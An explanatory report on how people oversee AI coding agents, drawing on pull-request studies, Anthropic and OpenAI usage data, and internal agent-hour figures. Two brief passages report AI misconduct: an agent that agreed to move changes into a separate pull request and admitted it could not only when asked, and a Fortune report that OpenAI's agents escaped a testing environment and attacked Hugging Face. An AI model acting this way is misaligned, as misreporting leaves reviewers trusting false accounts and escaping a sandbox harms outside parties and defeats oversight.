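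*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found a sharper difference in quick merges. Maintainers merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes and without recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. Nobody can read a large change in two minutes, though whoever ran the agent may have read it before opening the pull request. Practice varied widely between repositories, and only 7 of 316 had a stated policy on contributions from agents.

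#### One person in both roles

*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) reports that a single person both reviewed the agent's code and added their own in 78.9% of agents' pull requests, though the paper's counts (19,488 of 25,264) give 77%. In another tenth, one person reviewed the code without adding any. Several people took part in only about one in nine.

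These pull requests come from the same collection in which Duma and colleagues found human comments on only 5,350 pull requests, so most of Raida and Hou's reviewers cannot have commented. Raida and Hou's method also counts people who approved, merged or closed a pull request without commenting. The 78.9% therefore shows that one person was usually responsible for the agent's work, but not that this person checked it.

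Project size also partly explains the pattern. Projects with five or fewer contributors averaged about 50 agent pull requests from May to July 2025, against 6 or 7 in larger projects, though these averages are rough because they add up to more than the reported total. A project with one developer has nobody else to review the work. But even in large projects, one person usually handled the agent's work alone. Raida and Hou did not run the same count on human pull requests, so they can't say whether agents made lone review more common.

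If a lone reviewer left the older invoice database out of her request, she will probably not think of it when she reads the code either, though a colleague who once worked on that database might.

#### More discussion, fewer changes

When people do discuss an agent's code, the discussion is longer than for human code. Zhong and colleagues counted 11.8% more comments per conversation, close to the 9% that He and colleagues found inside the company. These counts include the agent's replies, so not all of the increase is human effort. In one 16-turn exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, and said it couldn't create one only when the reviewer asked where it was.

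The reviewer's first remarks also led to fewer changes when the code was by an agent. For human authors' code, 47.6% of conversations ended in a related change without any agent joining in, compared with 17.5% for agents' code before the agent replied. Both comparisons are based on whose account opened the pull request, so some of the "human" code was probably written by AI too.

### What reviewers say at another company

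Records like these can't show how reviewers experience the work. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. About 9% of those invited took part, and they compared their work with their memory of it before AI, so the percentages are rough.

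Many of the changes match those at the first company. Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. Overly large pull requests had become more common according to 60%, and less common according to 13%. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more frequent for 47% and less frequent for 19%, which makes it less likely that the silent approvals at the first company all followed careful readings. More than half also found reviewing more draining than before.

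Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviews now focused more on design and on the purpose of a change, while 14% disagreed. This shift is partly welcome, because reviewers can leave small faults to software and ask whether the change should exist. But several interviewees had made the shift because they no longer had time to read the details, which is where the silent defects were in the coding experiment.

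Authors are also checking less of their own work. Almost half of respondents said that authors were now more often unable to explain a change, while a quarter said this happened less often. One interviewee said that when they asked authors why they had done something, the authors answered that the AI did it and they left it that way. This weakens the most reassuring explanation of the first company's figures, that authors were reading the code before anyone else saw it.

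It also removes a shortcut for reviewers, who used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely. One interviewee now examines every pull request as if an intern had written it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, people judging AI-written pull requests paid more attention to the expertise of the person who prompted the AI, and to the size of the change, than to the usual signs of a reliable author. Reviewers can't tell from either one whether that person read the generated code.

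AI review did not solve the problem of volume. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 82% had used AI to help them review, and most respondents thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This is most likely because overloaded reviewers turn to AI first, but if AI saved them much work, their answers should have shown some sign of it. Reviewers may instead spend the time checking the AI's comments, which 28% said were hard or slow to verify at least half the time.

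The measures that respondents most often called helpful would shift work back to authors. They included having authors review their own code before submitting it and explain what a change is for. Newman and colleagues did not test whether either measure reduces defects or saves time overall. An author also needs minutes to read an agent's 61 lines properly, and a company's count of reviews would not include that time.

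## Usage records: success by task length with and without a person steering

Pull request counts don't capture what a person does while the agent is still working, but AI companies' usage records capture some of it. Anthropic has used its records to estimate how often Claude succeeds on tasks of different lengths, both in chats, where a person can correct it after each answer, and in requests from other software, where often nobody can.

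### Two curves from November 2025

Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million conversations from the Claude.ai chat service and a million records from Anthropic's API, through which customers' software sends requests to Claude. Both samples cover 13 to 20 November 2025, when, according to Anthropic's summary, people mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers matched each record to a task in O*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation, and plotted each task's success rate against the time a person would need for it.

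| | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| What one record contains | A whole conversation | One request and one response |
| Average time a person would need alone | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Average time with Claude | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of records rated successful | 67% | 49% |
| Task length at which the fitted line reaches 50% | About 19 hours (extrapolated) | 3.5 hours |

In the API data, success fell from about 60% on tasks under an hour to about 45% on tasks over five hours. It fell much more slowly in chat, where a person steers. At face value, steering lets people take on tasks more than five times as long at the same success rate, and the eight-hour invoice job would probably succeed in chat but fail without anyone steering.

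The 19-hour figure comes from extending a straight line, not from measuring a 50% success rate on 19-hour tasks, so it depends heavily on the slope. If the line passes through the chat averages, 67% success at 3.1 hours, success has to fall by about 1.1 percentage points per hour to reach 50% at 19 hours. A fall of 1.5 points per hour would move the crossing to 14 hours, and a fall of 0.8 would move it to 24. The figure also depends on using a straight line. With METR's logistic curve, which flattens out on long tasks, the crossing would probably come later still.

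On METR's curve, success approaches 100% as tasks get very short, but about 40% of the API tasks under an hour failed. The failure rate was only 15 points higher for tasks over five hours. Most of the failures must have some cause other than length, unless the method of judging them is faulty.

### Claude as the judge

Appel and colleagues could not observe how long a job would really have taken or whether anyone used the result, so they had Claude read each transcript, estimate how long the task would take a person without AI, and judge whether Claude had completed it. To check these ratings, they compared them with a human researcher's on a small set of chats in which users had sent feedback, and used internal and synthetic data for the API. Claude's ratings matched the human ones better when it was asked a simple question about success than when it was asked a detailed one. They describe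 the measures as directionally accurate, not exact. Claude may also miss an error in an answer for the same reason it made the error, as may a checking agent built on the same model as the worker.

The judge also had less evidence to work with in the API data. Each record holds a single request and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. If an agent is halfway through repairing a program, the record may show it only opening a file, so the task looks unfinished. In a chat, the judge can read the user's next message and see whether the answer worked.

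Some API records also come from work that involves a person. In *Learning curves*, the next edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) explains that Claude Code made up a large share of the API sample by February and that it splits a job into many small API calls. A programmer may have been steering throughout the job, but the separate calls would not show it.

The 3.5-hour figure probably also depends on how tasks are weighted. The fitted line is still above 50% at 1.7 hours, the task length of the average API request, yet only 49% of all requests succeeded. This is likely because the curve weights rare and common kinds of task equally, while the overall rate counts every request. A curve weighted by number of requests might cross 50% at a much shorter task length.

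### Why the gap is not the value of steering

Appel and colleagues suggest that conversation breaks a complex task into smaller steps and lets the user correct course after each. This is plausible and fits the earlier calculation, in which ten checks along the way worked better than one at the end when the agent had to redo faulty work. But users pick their own tasks, whereas METR gives every model the same ones. API customers pick jobs that suit automation, chat users pick jobs that suit going back and forth, and both avoid jobs they expect to fail.

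In chat, the length of a task also depends partly on how well it goes. Suppose the employee asks Claude for the code that fetches the invoices. If the code works, she asks for the download page and then for tests, and the conversation counts as a success on an eight-hour task. If the code is useless, she gives up after ten minutes, and the conversation counts as a failure on a one-hour task. This would make long tasks look easier than they are, even if none of her corrections helped. If she instead opens a new conversation for each part, the job counts as several short successes, although the parts may not fit together.

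Nobody has measured how large these distortions are. Researchers could do so by giving one model a fixed set of long tasks, letting people intervene in a random half, and recording how much time the interventions took.

That time matters because steering takes attention. By the averages in the table, chat users get about 12 hours' worth of human work for each hour spent with Claude, and API users get about 20. If only successful tasks are counted, the figures fall to roughly 8 and 10, so the API stays ahead despite its lower success rate. These ratios are crude because Claude estimated all of the times, and the estimates leave out any checking after the transcript ends. Leaving out that checking favours the API, because half of its results are failures that somebody still has to find.

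Appel and colleagues make a similar adjustment for the whole economy. They had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade. When they multiply the time saved on each task by its success rate, the estimate falls to 1.2 points using the chat data and 1.0 using the API data. The adjustment removes the benefit of failed tasks but does not subtract the time people spend finding out which tasks failed.

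### No newer curves, but some evidence on steering

Anthropic has not updated the two curves in the main text of either later edition, and in mid-November its page for the index still listed June 2026 as the last update. The figures therefore predate Claude Opus 4.5 and all later models. A new curve would not necessarily show higher success rates, because people may give better models harder work.

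In the March edition, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow kind of task, and 4 after also controlling for factors such as model and country. The longer-term users also went back and forth with Claude more and handed over whole tasks less. They may have learned to steer, but people who got poor results may also have left before reaching six months.

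In its June edition, Anthropic compares how people make the same thing in different products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, while the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. Claude Code users left more decisions to Claude for 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown. About two-thirds of the average difference in delegation across all conversations came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and a gap remained when both groups used the same model. How much people steer therefore depends partly on the product they use, not only on how much help the task needs. The comparison doesn't cover whether the longer conversations produced better posts.

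More output from Claude did not mean less work for the person. In work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the lowest-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

### How long Claude Code runs before it stops

Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, which it cannot do with separate API calls. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) measures the length of a *turn*, which runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from about 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

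Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code data from an analytics firm's customers, reports a median turn length of one minute, and 94 minutes for the longest one in a thousand turns. These durations include idle time, and one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. In 83% of the longest turns, a person was active for no more than 30% of the time. The share of time a person is active falls almost automatically as turns get longer, since 20 minutes of activity is two-thirds of a half-hour turn but only about a fifth of a 94-minute one.

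Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, and METR had estimated that Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours, at a 50% success rate. Anthropic warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable, and much of the apparent gap comes from measuring turns in agent time and METR's tasks in human time. If an agent works eight times as fast as a person, the rate used in the earlier table, a 45-minute turn covers six hours of human work, which is more than METR's estimate.

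The median turn would cover about six minutes of human work. Many of these turns are short because the request was small or because Claude asked a question. Users also have good reason to stay well below a 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action. Users can switch this off, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

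Anthropic suggests that people change how they supervise. Beginners who approve every action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Someone who lets Claude run has to watch for trouble and stop it. If this is right, experienced users still oversee Claude, but they do it during its actions rather than before them.

Interrupting when needed, instead of approving every action, could save a lot of attention. In Anthropic's later data, a typical Claude Code session has about four turns of around ten actions each, so approving every action would take up to 40 decisions. At the rates above, a beginner interrupts 0.2 times per session and an experienced user 0.36 times, or about one more interruption every six sessions. The saving is much smaller if the experienced user has to watch the screen to know when to interrupt, and the records don't show whether anyone is watching.

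The extra interruptions may not come from closer monitoring. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. That is a fair reading of a rise of four percentage points, although the rate nearly doubled. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input from any user. The two trends are separate averages, so the interruptions could come mostly from sessions in which the user still approves each action.

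Users interrupted Claude for many reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7% because the user already had enough help, and 7% because the user wanted to take the next step personally. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they add context or a correction in about 3% of turns. Calculating the share of errors that users catch would require knowing how many turns contained an error. Frequent interruptions may mean that a user is alert or that the request was poorly written.

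Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). In about a third of cases, it needed the person to provide something, such as test results or a password. Answering these questions also takes attention, but the user doesn't have to notice the problem first. Anthropic notes that some of these stops may be unnecessary and that Claude may fail to stop when it should.

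Anthropic looked at individual uses of a tool, such as editing a file, in the API data. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. This is also a much looser measure of oversight than the approval steps in the n8n templates, since a person can be involved in a task without checking the action. Still, it is fairly clear that people were less involved in the individual steps of harder tasks, where agents take more steps.

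### Who makes the decisions, and what expertise adds

People who approve fewer steps may still decide what the agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the important decisions in each session and attributed each one to Claude or the user. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

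Claude took about eight actions per prompt when the user kept control of execution and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning. The employee in the invoice job could therefore save prompts by letting Claude choose the plan, but planning was her best chance to notice the missing database.

Claude also rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Users could count as experts without knowing how to code. For example, an accountant who had never used Python could qualify by telling Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce.

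The researchers counted a session as a *verified success* if the classifier labeled the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes to the code, or the user's confirmation.

| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
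| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures compare sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the user's broad occupation group. Most of the gain comes between the novice and intermediate levels. Software professionals reached verified success in 30% of sessions and everyone else in 26%, so understanding the task seems to matter more than having a coding job.

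Part of the link between expertise and success may be circular, because the classifier rates both from the same transcript. A user whose session goes badly may look less expert. A user who asks Claude to run tests also scores higher on expertise, and the tests provide the evidence that verified success requires. Testing is a weaker explanation for the difference in partial success, which doesn't require that evidence.

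The success measure also misses the errors that matter most for oversight. A session that ended with one of the silent defects from the coding experiment would probably have counted as a verified success. In that experiment, advanced programmers outperformed intermediate ones at fixing such defects by much more than experts outperform intermediates in the usage records. Deep expertise may therefore help more than these records suggest, although the experiment was small and classified people by programming skill.

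Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output in an expert's session, compared with five actions and 600 words in a novice's. But experts do different work, and after controls for the type and value of the task and other factors, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the whole scale, experts got about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output per prompt, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times before the controls. Training staff in the subject might reduce how often they have to prompt an agent, but by much less than the raw comparison suggests.

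### Longer requests from Codex users

Customers are also asking agents for longer pieces of work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) covers the use of its agent Codex. By May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes, 70.2% had made one of more than an hour, and 25.6% had made one of more than eight hours. The eight-hour group had grown fastest since December, from a low base. (OpenAI's own staff are covered in "Inside OpenAI and Anthropic: more agent hours than human hours".)

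A language model estimated these lengths from the transcripts of 0.1% of users, and OpenAI calls the results directional. The 25.6% is the share of users who made at least one request estimated to exceed eight hours, so such requests could still be rare. If every user sent 200 requests, each with the same chance of exceeding eight hours, a chance of about one in 700 would produce that share. The share would also rise if people used Codex more often, even if the typical request didn't change.

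The figures cover what people asked Codex to do, whether or not it succeeded, and someone still has to check whether it did. Under the earlier illustrative rule, an eight-hour request takes 53 minutes of a person's attention. Only about one in a thousand of the Claude Code turns Anthropic recorded ran that long without a break.

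## Inside OpenAI and Anthropic: more agent hours than human hours

OpenAI and Anthropic also track how their own employees use agents, and at both companies agents now run for more hours than people work. In August 2026 the ratio was about 3 to 1 in OpenAI's research organisation and 6 to 1 at Anthropic. Both companies are reporting on themselves and sell the agents they describe. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay about what AI lets businesses afford to do, uses the company's ratio as an example.

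| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours per human hour | 3.1 | 6 |
| Whose work | Research organisation | Whole company |
| When agents first passed people | About June 2026 | March 2026, on a broader count of agents |

### What an agent-workday is

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports 3.1 *agent-workdays* for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime. Agents therefore run for a total of 24.8 hours for each eight-hour day a person works, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains.

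Three agents running during office hours, or one running day and night, would give about that ratio. The ratio doesn't show how many agents a researcher supervises at a time. It also doesn't measure output, since an hour spent on a failed attempt counts as much as an hour on a good one.

The average probably hides large differences between people. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. If runtime is distributed like spending, a small group of heavy users accounts for much of the 3.1. (OpenAI calls everyone in its research organisation a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.)

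More researchers now run four or more agents at once. OpenAI measures this by the largest number of agents each person has running at the same time each day, including *subagents*, which are agents started by another agent. Someone who starts one agent, which briefly starts three more, counts as running four even if she reads only the first one's answer. The increase is good evidence that multi-agent workflows are spreading, but it is little evidence of how many agents one person can keep busy, which is N in the earlier model.

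Agents have also saved some human attention. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. Researchers also post less in a main internal channel for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. A measure of how often people correct their agents would not include this saving, because the time saved is that of the colleagues who used to answer.

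### How often researchers step in

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. But agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on more complex tasks. Over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group involved at least one intervention.

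The "4–8 hours" is an estimate of how long the tasks would take a person. Some press reports took it for the time the agents worked, which would make the tasks much bigger. An agent working eight times as fast as a person, as in the earlier illustration, would need 30 to 60 minutes for such a task.

The finding counts interventions in successful tasks, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agents would have failed without help. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks in this group, 60 succeed, and 33 of the 60 involve an intervention. Alone, the agents would have succeeded at only 27 tasks if all 33 needed the intervention, and at all 60 if none did. An intervention might be a researcher rescuing a failing run or asking for a different colour in a chart. Anthropic's customers also interrupted Claude for many reasons other than a mistake.

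Interventions could even look harmful in such data. If 30 of the 40 failed tasks also involved an intervention, then tasks with one succeeded 52% of the time and tasks without one 73%. The likely reason would be that people step in when a run is already going badly.

We also can't work out the oversight burden from this figure, because it doesn't include how long the interventions took. The 33 researchers would have spent about half an hour in total if each typed a one-minute correction, but 33 hours if each spent an hour debugging. The figure also leaves out any checking after the agent finished, which may well have taken longer than a one-minute correction.

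The success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those probably include a good deal of open-ended research, where a person would also need longer to judge the result. So the rates are likely too high for research as a whole, although the rise over time could still be real if the excluded share stayed about the same.

Although over half of the successful tasks had an intervention, a substantial minority had none. In those tasks, the agents did without correction what would take a person half a day or more. OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intervention figure covers tasks of at most one working day, so it is only indirect evidence about those longer tasks.

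People can't intervene in something they don't notice. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI later expanded the coverage of its automatic monitoring.

### Anthropic's staff in 2025

A year earlier, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were the best models available, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some respondents took "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no verification, and others that it needs only a light check.

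Engineers preferred to delegate tasks they could check easily. One called Claude amazing wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Another described a "cold start problem". Claude lacked much of what the engineer knew about the team's code, and doing the work was often quicker than writing that knowledge down. Both engineers estimated their oversight burden before deciding whether to use an agent, the first for verification and the second for context selection.

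Claude Code took about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 actions six months earlier. People reported that they got more done in almost every category of work, but some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug its code or work harder to understand code they hadn't written.

These were self-reports, and Anthropic itself cites METR's finding that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. The engineers also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise, including nice-to-have dashboards and small repairs that people usually put off. That figure helps in judging how much Anthropic loses when an agent sits idle.

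### Six agent hours for every employee hour

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, two of the four researchers are economists at Anthropic, and the other two work at MIT and the software company Atlassian. They used internal data and 17 interviews with employees.

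The sixfold figure covers only *interactive* agents, which an employee directs, and leaves out agents that run entirely by themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the study, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. In March, agents had overtaken people for the first time, but that comparison counted autonomous and interactive agents together, according to Anthropic as quoted in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* The two figures therefore don't show growth from one to six in five months. On the March definition, the August ratio would be higher than six.

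Some of the hours may reflect pressure to use the agents. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that one employee spoke of an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. The title is another employee's description of the job.

Employees also use Claude to manage other agents. This "meta-work" made up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026. It includes monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what agents are doing. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists further examples from the study, such as an agent that sorts requests from other agents, performance reviews for agents, and one agent checking another's output. Infrastructure staff did the most meta-work, at 29%.

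The 22% figure is a share of sessions, so it doesn't measure how much of their time employees spend managing agents. A session may take an employee two minutes or two hours, and Claude does part of the work in it. Some of these sessions should also reduce the burden later. An employee who spends an afternoon building a tool that sorts requests adds to the meta-work that day, but she may save herself an hour every day afterwards.

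An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. If every request sounds equally urgent, the engineer has to open each one to learn which can wait. Hochstein sees this as an old problem in automation research and says a good teammate needs some idea of what the other person is doing before interrupting.

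### Agents that wait 80% of the time

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is the bottleneck for agent output. The most striking evidence is that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. (The summary line of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article turns this into 80% of session *delays*, a different claim that could be true even if agents hardly ever waited.)

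Agents sitting idle 80% of the time is less wasteful than it would be for factory machines. A machine costs a lot to buy whether or not it runs, while a waiting agent generates no text and uses little computing power. How much the delay matters depends on what the agent is waiting to hear, as with an unanswered e-mail.

The waiting time may also include nights. Suppose an agent works for three hours during an afternoon and waits for a total of 45 minutes while an employee reads its questions, so waiting makes up 20% of the session. At six o'clock the agent asks another question, but the employee goes home and answers at nine the next morning. The session has now lasted 18 hours and 45 minutes, and the agent has waited for 84% of it. A session could also appear to be waiting when the agent has finished and the employee has left the window open.

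Even if we count only working hours, the waiting share depends heavily on how many sessions people open. Take an employee whose agents each run for 10 minutes and then need 5 minutes of her attention:

| | Share of time each agent waits or has her attention | Share of her time spent on agents | Results per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, served as soon as they finish | 33% | 100% | 12 |
| Ten agents, served in turn | 80% | 100% | 12 |
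| One agent, served every 50 minutes | 80% | 10% | 1.2 |

With three agents she is already fully occupied. Opening seven more raises the waiting share from 33% to 80% and adds nothing to her output. In the last row the share is also 80%, but she spends 90% of her day on other things. So an 80% share could come from someone overwhelmed by agents or someone who checks on one between meetings.

Anthropic's other figures make the first case more likely, at least for heavy users. If the six agent hours exclude waiting, and agents work for only a fifth of each session, sessions are open for 30 hours per employee hour. That would be a lot of open sessions, even spread over nights and weekends. If the six hours include waiting, agents are active for only 1.2 hours per employee hour, which is much easier to supervise. These two readings differ more than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

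Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The calculation assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, according to Hochstein, which comes to about 300,000 words in a 40-hour week, or roughly three novels. Nobody needs to read all of that, because much of an agent's output is intermediate steps and drafts it later replaces. But 250 words a minute is an ordinary reading speed, and someone checking a contract for a wrong figure will read more slowly.

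### Is attention really the bottleneck?

Strictly speaking, attention is the bottleneck if an extra hour of human attention would produce more useful work and extra agents would not. The waiting share doesn't show whether that is the case. Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Anthropic loses little if many of the waiting agents are working on something like the optional dashboards in the 2025 survey, but a ten-minute wait could be expensive if one of them has found a fault in a live system.

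How employees spend their time is better evidence. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and technical staff who don't manage people spend 16% more. If idle agents were a serious loss, meetings would be an obvious thing to cut. Employees may go because the meetings are worth more to the company than the agents' output would be, or because a company that has tripled in size in a year needs more coordination. The agents may also be waiting for decisions that people can only make together. In that case attention is scarce, but an individual employee can't fix the problem by answering her agents faster.

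OpenAI says computing power also restricts research and may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but available computing power grew a lot over that period, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

Safety rules also limited the work. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments because the model might have dangerous cyber capabilities. More attention from staff would not have lifted this restriction. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Researchers offset about 85% of the drop by using other models instead.

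Still, the claim is worth taking seriously. Employees describe being overwhelmed and are building tools to cope, and OpenAI's researchers still intervene in many long tasks that succeed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the idea that people are holding its agents back, since it implies that the agents are good enough. OpenAI's intervention figure also supports the claim, even though it is less flattering to OpenAI's product.

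### More changes, less attention for each

The rapid growth in output is the clearest problem for the bottleneck claim. In October 2026, Anthropic reported merging over 30,000 changes a day into its code, up from about 2,500. Hiring explains only part of the increase. According to NDTV, code commits per engineer rose to about five times their level six months earlier. (A commit is a saved set of changes, and one pull request may contain several.) For comparison, merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when Anthropic's engineers first adopted Claude Code.

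Wilmers and colleagues also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring more productive people can't alone explain the increase at Anthropic. But employees may have adopted the tools when they had more to do, a problem that also affects the study of the software company that doubled its pull requests.

If engineers spend about as much time on code as before, each commit now gets roughly a fifth of the attention it used to. Some of that reduction may be harmless if the changes are smaller or automatic tests are better. As NDTV reports, the researchers note that more code isn't necessarily better. Attention could also fall without anybody deciding to reduce it. A professor at Drexel University, quoted by Inc. Russia, warns that when AI works reliably for months, employees get used to checks that rarely change the result.

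How much a company can produce with limited human attention therefore depends on how carefully it checks the work, and it can produce more by checking less carefully. If Anthropic wanted a person to spend ten minutes checking every merged change, 2,500 changes a day would take 52 people working full time. At 30,000 changes a day, it would take 625 people, more than a sixth of the company's roughly 3,500 employees.

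## Researchers who direct several agents

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) records how one researcher's time divided between briefing agents, repairing their tools and checking their results during a small project in February 2026. Company-wide ratios of agent hours to human hours don't show this breakdown. The researcher used several models to write over 2,000 mathematics questions in the style of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and to compare them with official ones. The project took ten days, about 80 hours of the researcher's time, and $62 in model fees on top of subscriptions.

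### Two thousand exam questions

The researcher started with the official question bank, and a model converted its PDF files into 1,071 structured multiple-choice questions. Other tools split four open textbooks into short passages and matched each official question to the closest passages. Two small models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each wrote new questions from these passages, using the topic and difficulty of the originals. The same two models graded the official questions and both new sets.

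The researcher chose the research question, the official exam as the baseline, and the standard for calling two sets of questions equivalent. An AI system drafted the grading criteria, which grew from 15 to 24 during the project. An's estimate of the hours is approximate:

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Defining the question and the comparison | 8 |
| Obtaining and formatting the data | 10 |
| Building, running and repairing the pipeline | 42 |
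| Designing the evaluation and the statistics | 12 |
| Checking quality and interpreting the results | 8 |

More than half the time went into the software that passes material between the models. Some of that time was spent on context selection, since the matching step determines which passage a model sees before it writes a question. If the researcher wanted 20,000 questions instead of 2,000, most of this work would not need repeating, but more checking would be needed.

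If the researcher had spent all eight hours of checking on reading the new questions, each would have received 13 seconds. Instead, the researcher checked samples and left the grading to the two models. Average grades ranged from 4.64 to 4.89 out of 5, and both models gave the official questions the lowest average. An suspects that the new questions are closer to the style the models prefer.

An concludes that the new questions are not fully comparable to the official ones, because only 9 to 12 of the 24 criteria passed a test of equivalence. One of the reported differences is in "skill depth", or how rigorously a question tests the intended skill. But a criterion fails if any two of the three sets differ too much in either direction, and both models gave the official questions the lowest score for skill depth. Either the small models wrote deeper questions than professional exam writers,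 or they are poor judges of depth. Ratings by human experts could settle this, but An acknowledges that the study has none and that no students took the questions. An expert spending two minutes per question would need 71 hours to rate the new ones, nearly as long as the whole project took.

An also estimates that a doctoral student would need six months to do the project by hand. An made this estimate in retrospect and included eight weeks for writing and reviewing questions, so the comparison is between reviewed questions and mostly unreviewed ones.

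The person interpreting the grades needs to know how the data was made. For example, the Gemini model marked the official questions down for inventing content, giving them 4.18 on that criterion against about 4.9 for the new ones. An attributes the lower score to the PDF conversion, which had lost a graph that some official questions refer to, so the model treated the reference as made up.

### Keeping a twenty-hour session on track

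*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to let an agent do mathematics and machine-learning research on its own for much longer. In the longest session, an agent worked for over 20 hours and ran more than 40 experiments, several in parallel, on a method for training language models. It spent most of that time waiting for training runs to finish.

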